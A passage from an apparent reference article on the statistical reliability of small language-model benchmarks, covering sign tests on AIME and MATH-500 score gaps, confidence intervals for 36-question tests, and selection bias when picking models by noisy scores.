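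*Noisy Data is Destructive* used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. This makes the test repeatable but gives only one answer per question, so a slight change to the model can turn a borderline question from right to wrong. The noisy model scored 10 points lower than the clean one on two years of AIME, a difference of six questions out of 60. If the clean model got six questions right that the noisy one missed, and missed none that the noisy one got right, a sign test gives p = 0.03. If the clean model won eight and lost two, the net difference is the same but p = 0.11. The 9-point loss on MATH-500 is 45 questions, and even if the two models disagreed on about 200 questions, p would be about 0.002 (this reference's own calculations). The larger test shows that these two trained models differ, but not whether retraining both with new seeds would give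 a similar gap.

Small tests are especially misleading when researchers use them to choose among models. Verma picked a version of a search model that had scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two tests of about 36 questions. On 500 questions each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. A single score near 50% on 36 questions has a 95% interval of about 16 points either way, and choosing the highest of several such scores tends to select one that was raised by chance.

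Larger tests don't remove every problem. Two of Verma's 500-question evaluations of the same model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap that Verma has not explained. In another case, a trained model scored 16.7 points above its starting point when it answered directly and 23.6 points below it when it could reason first. Gaps this large exceed most of the losses in dispute here, so losses from different papers are hard to compare. Within a study, the clean and noisy models need the same prompts, answer length and method of extracting answers.
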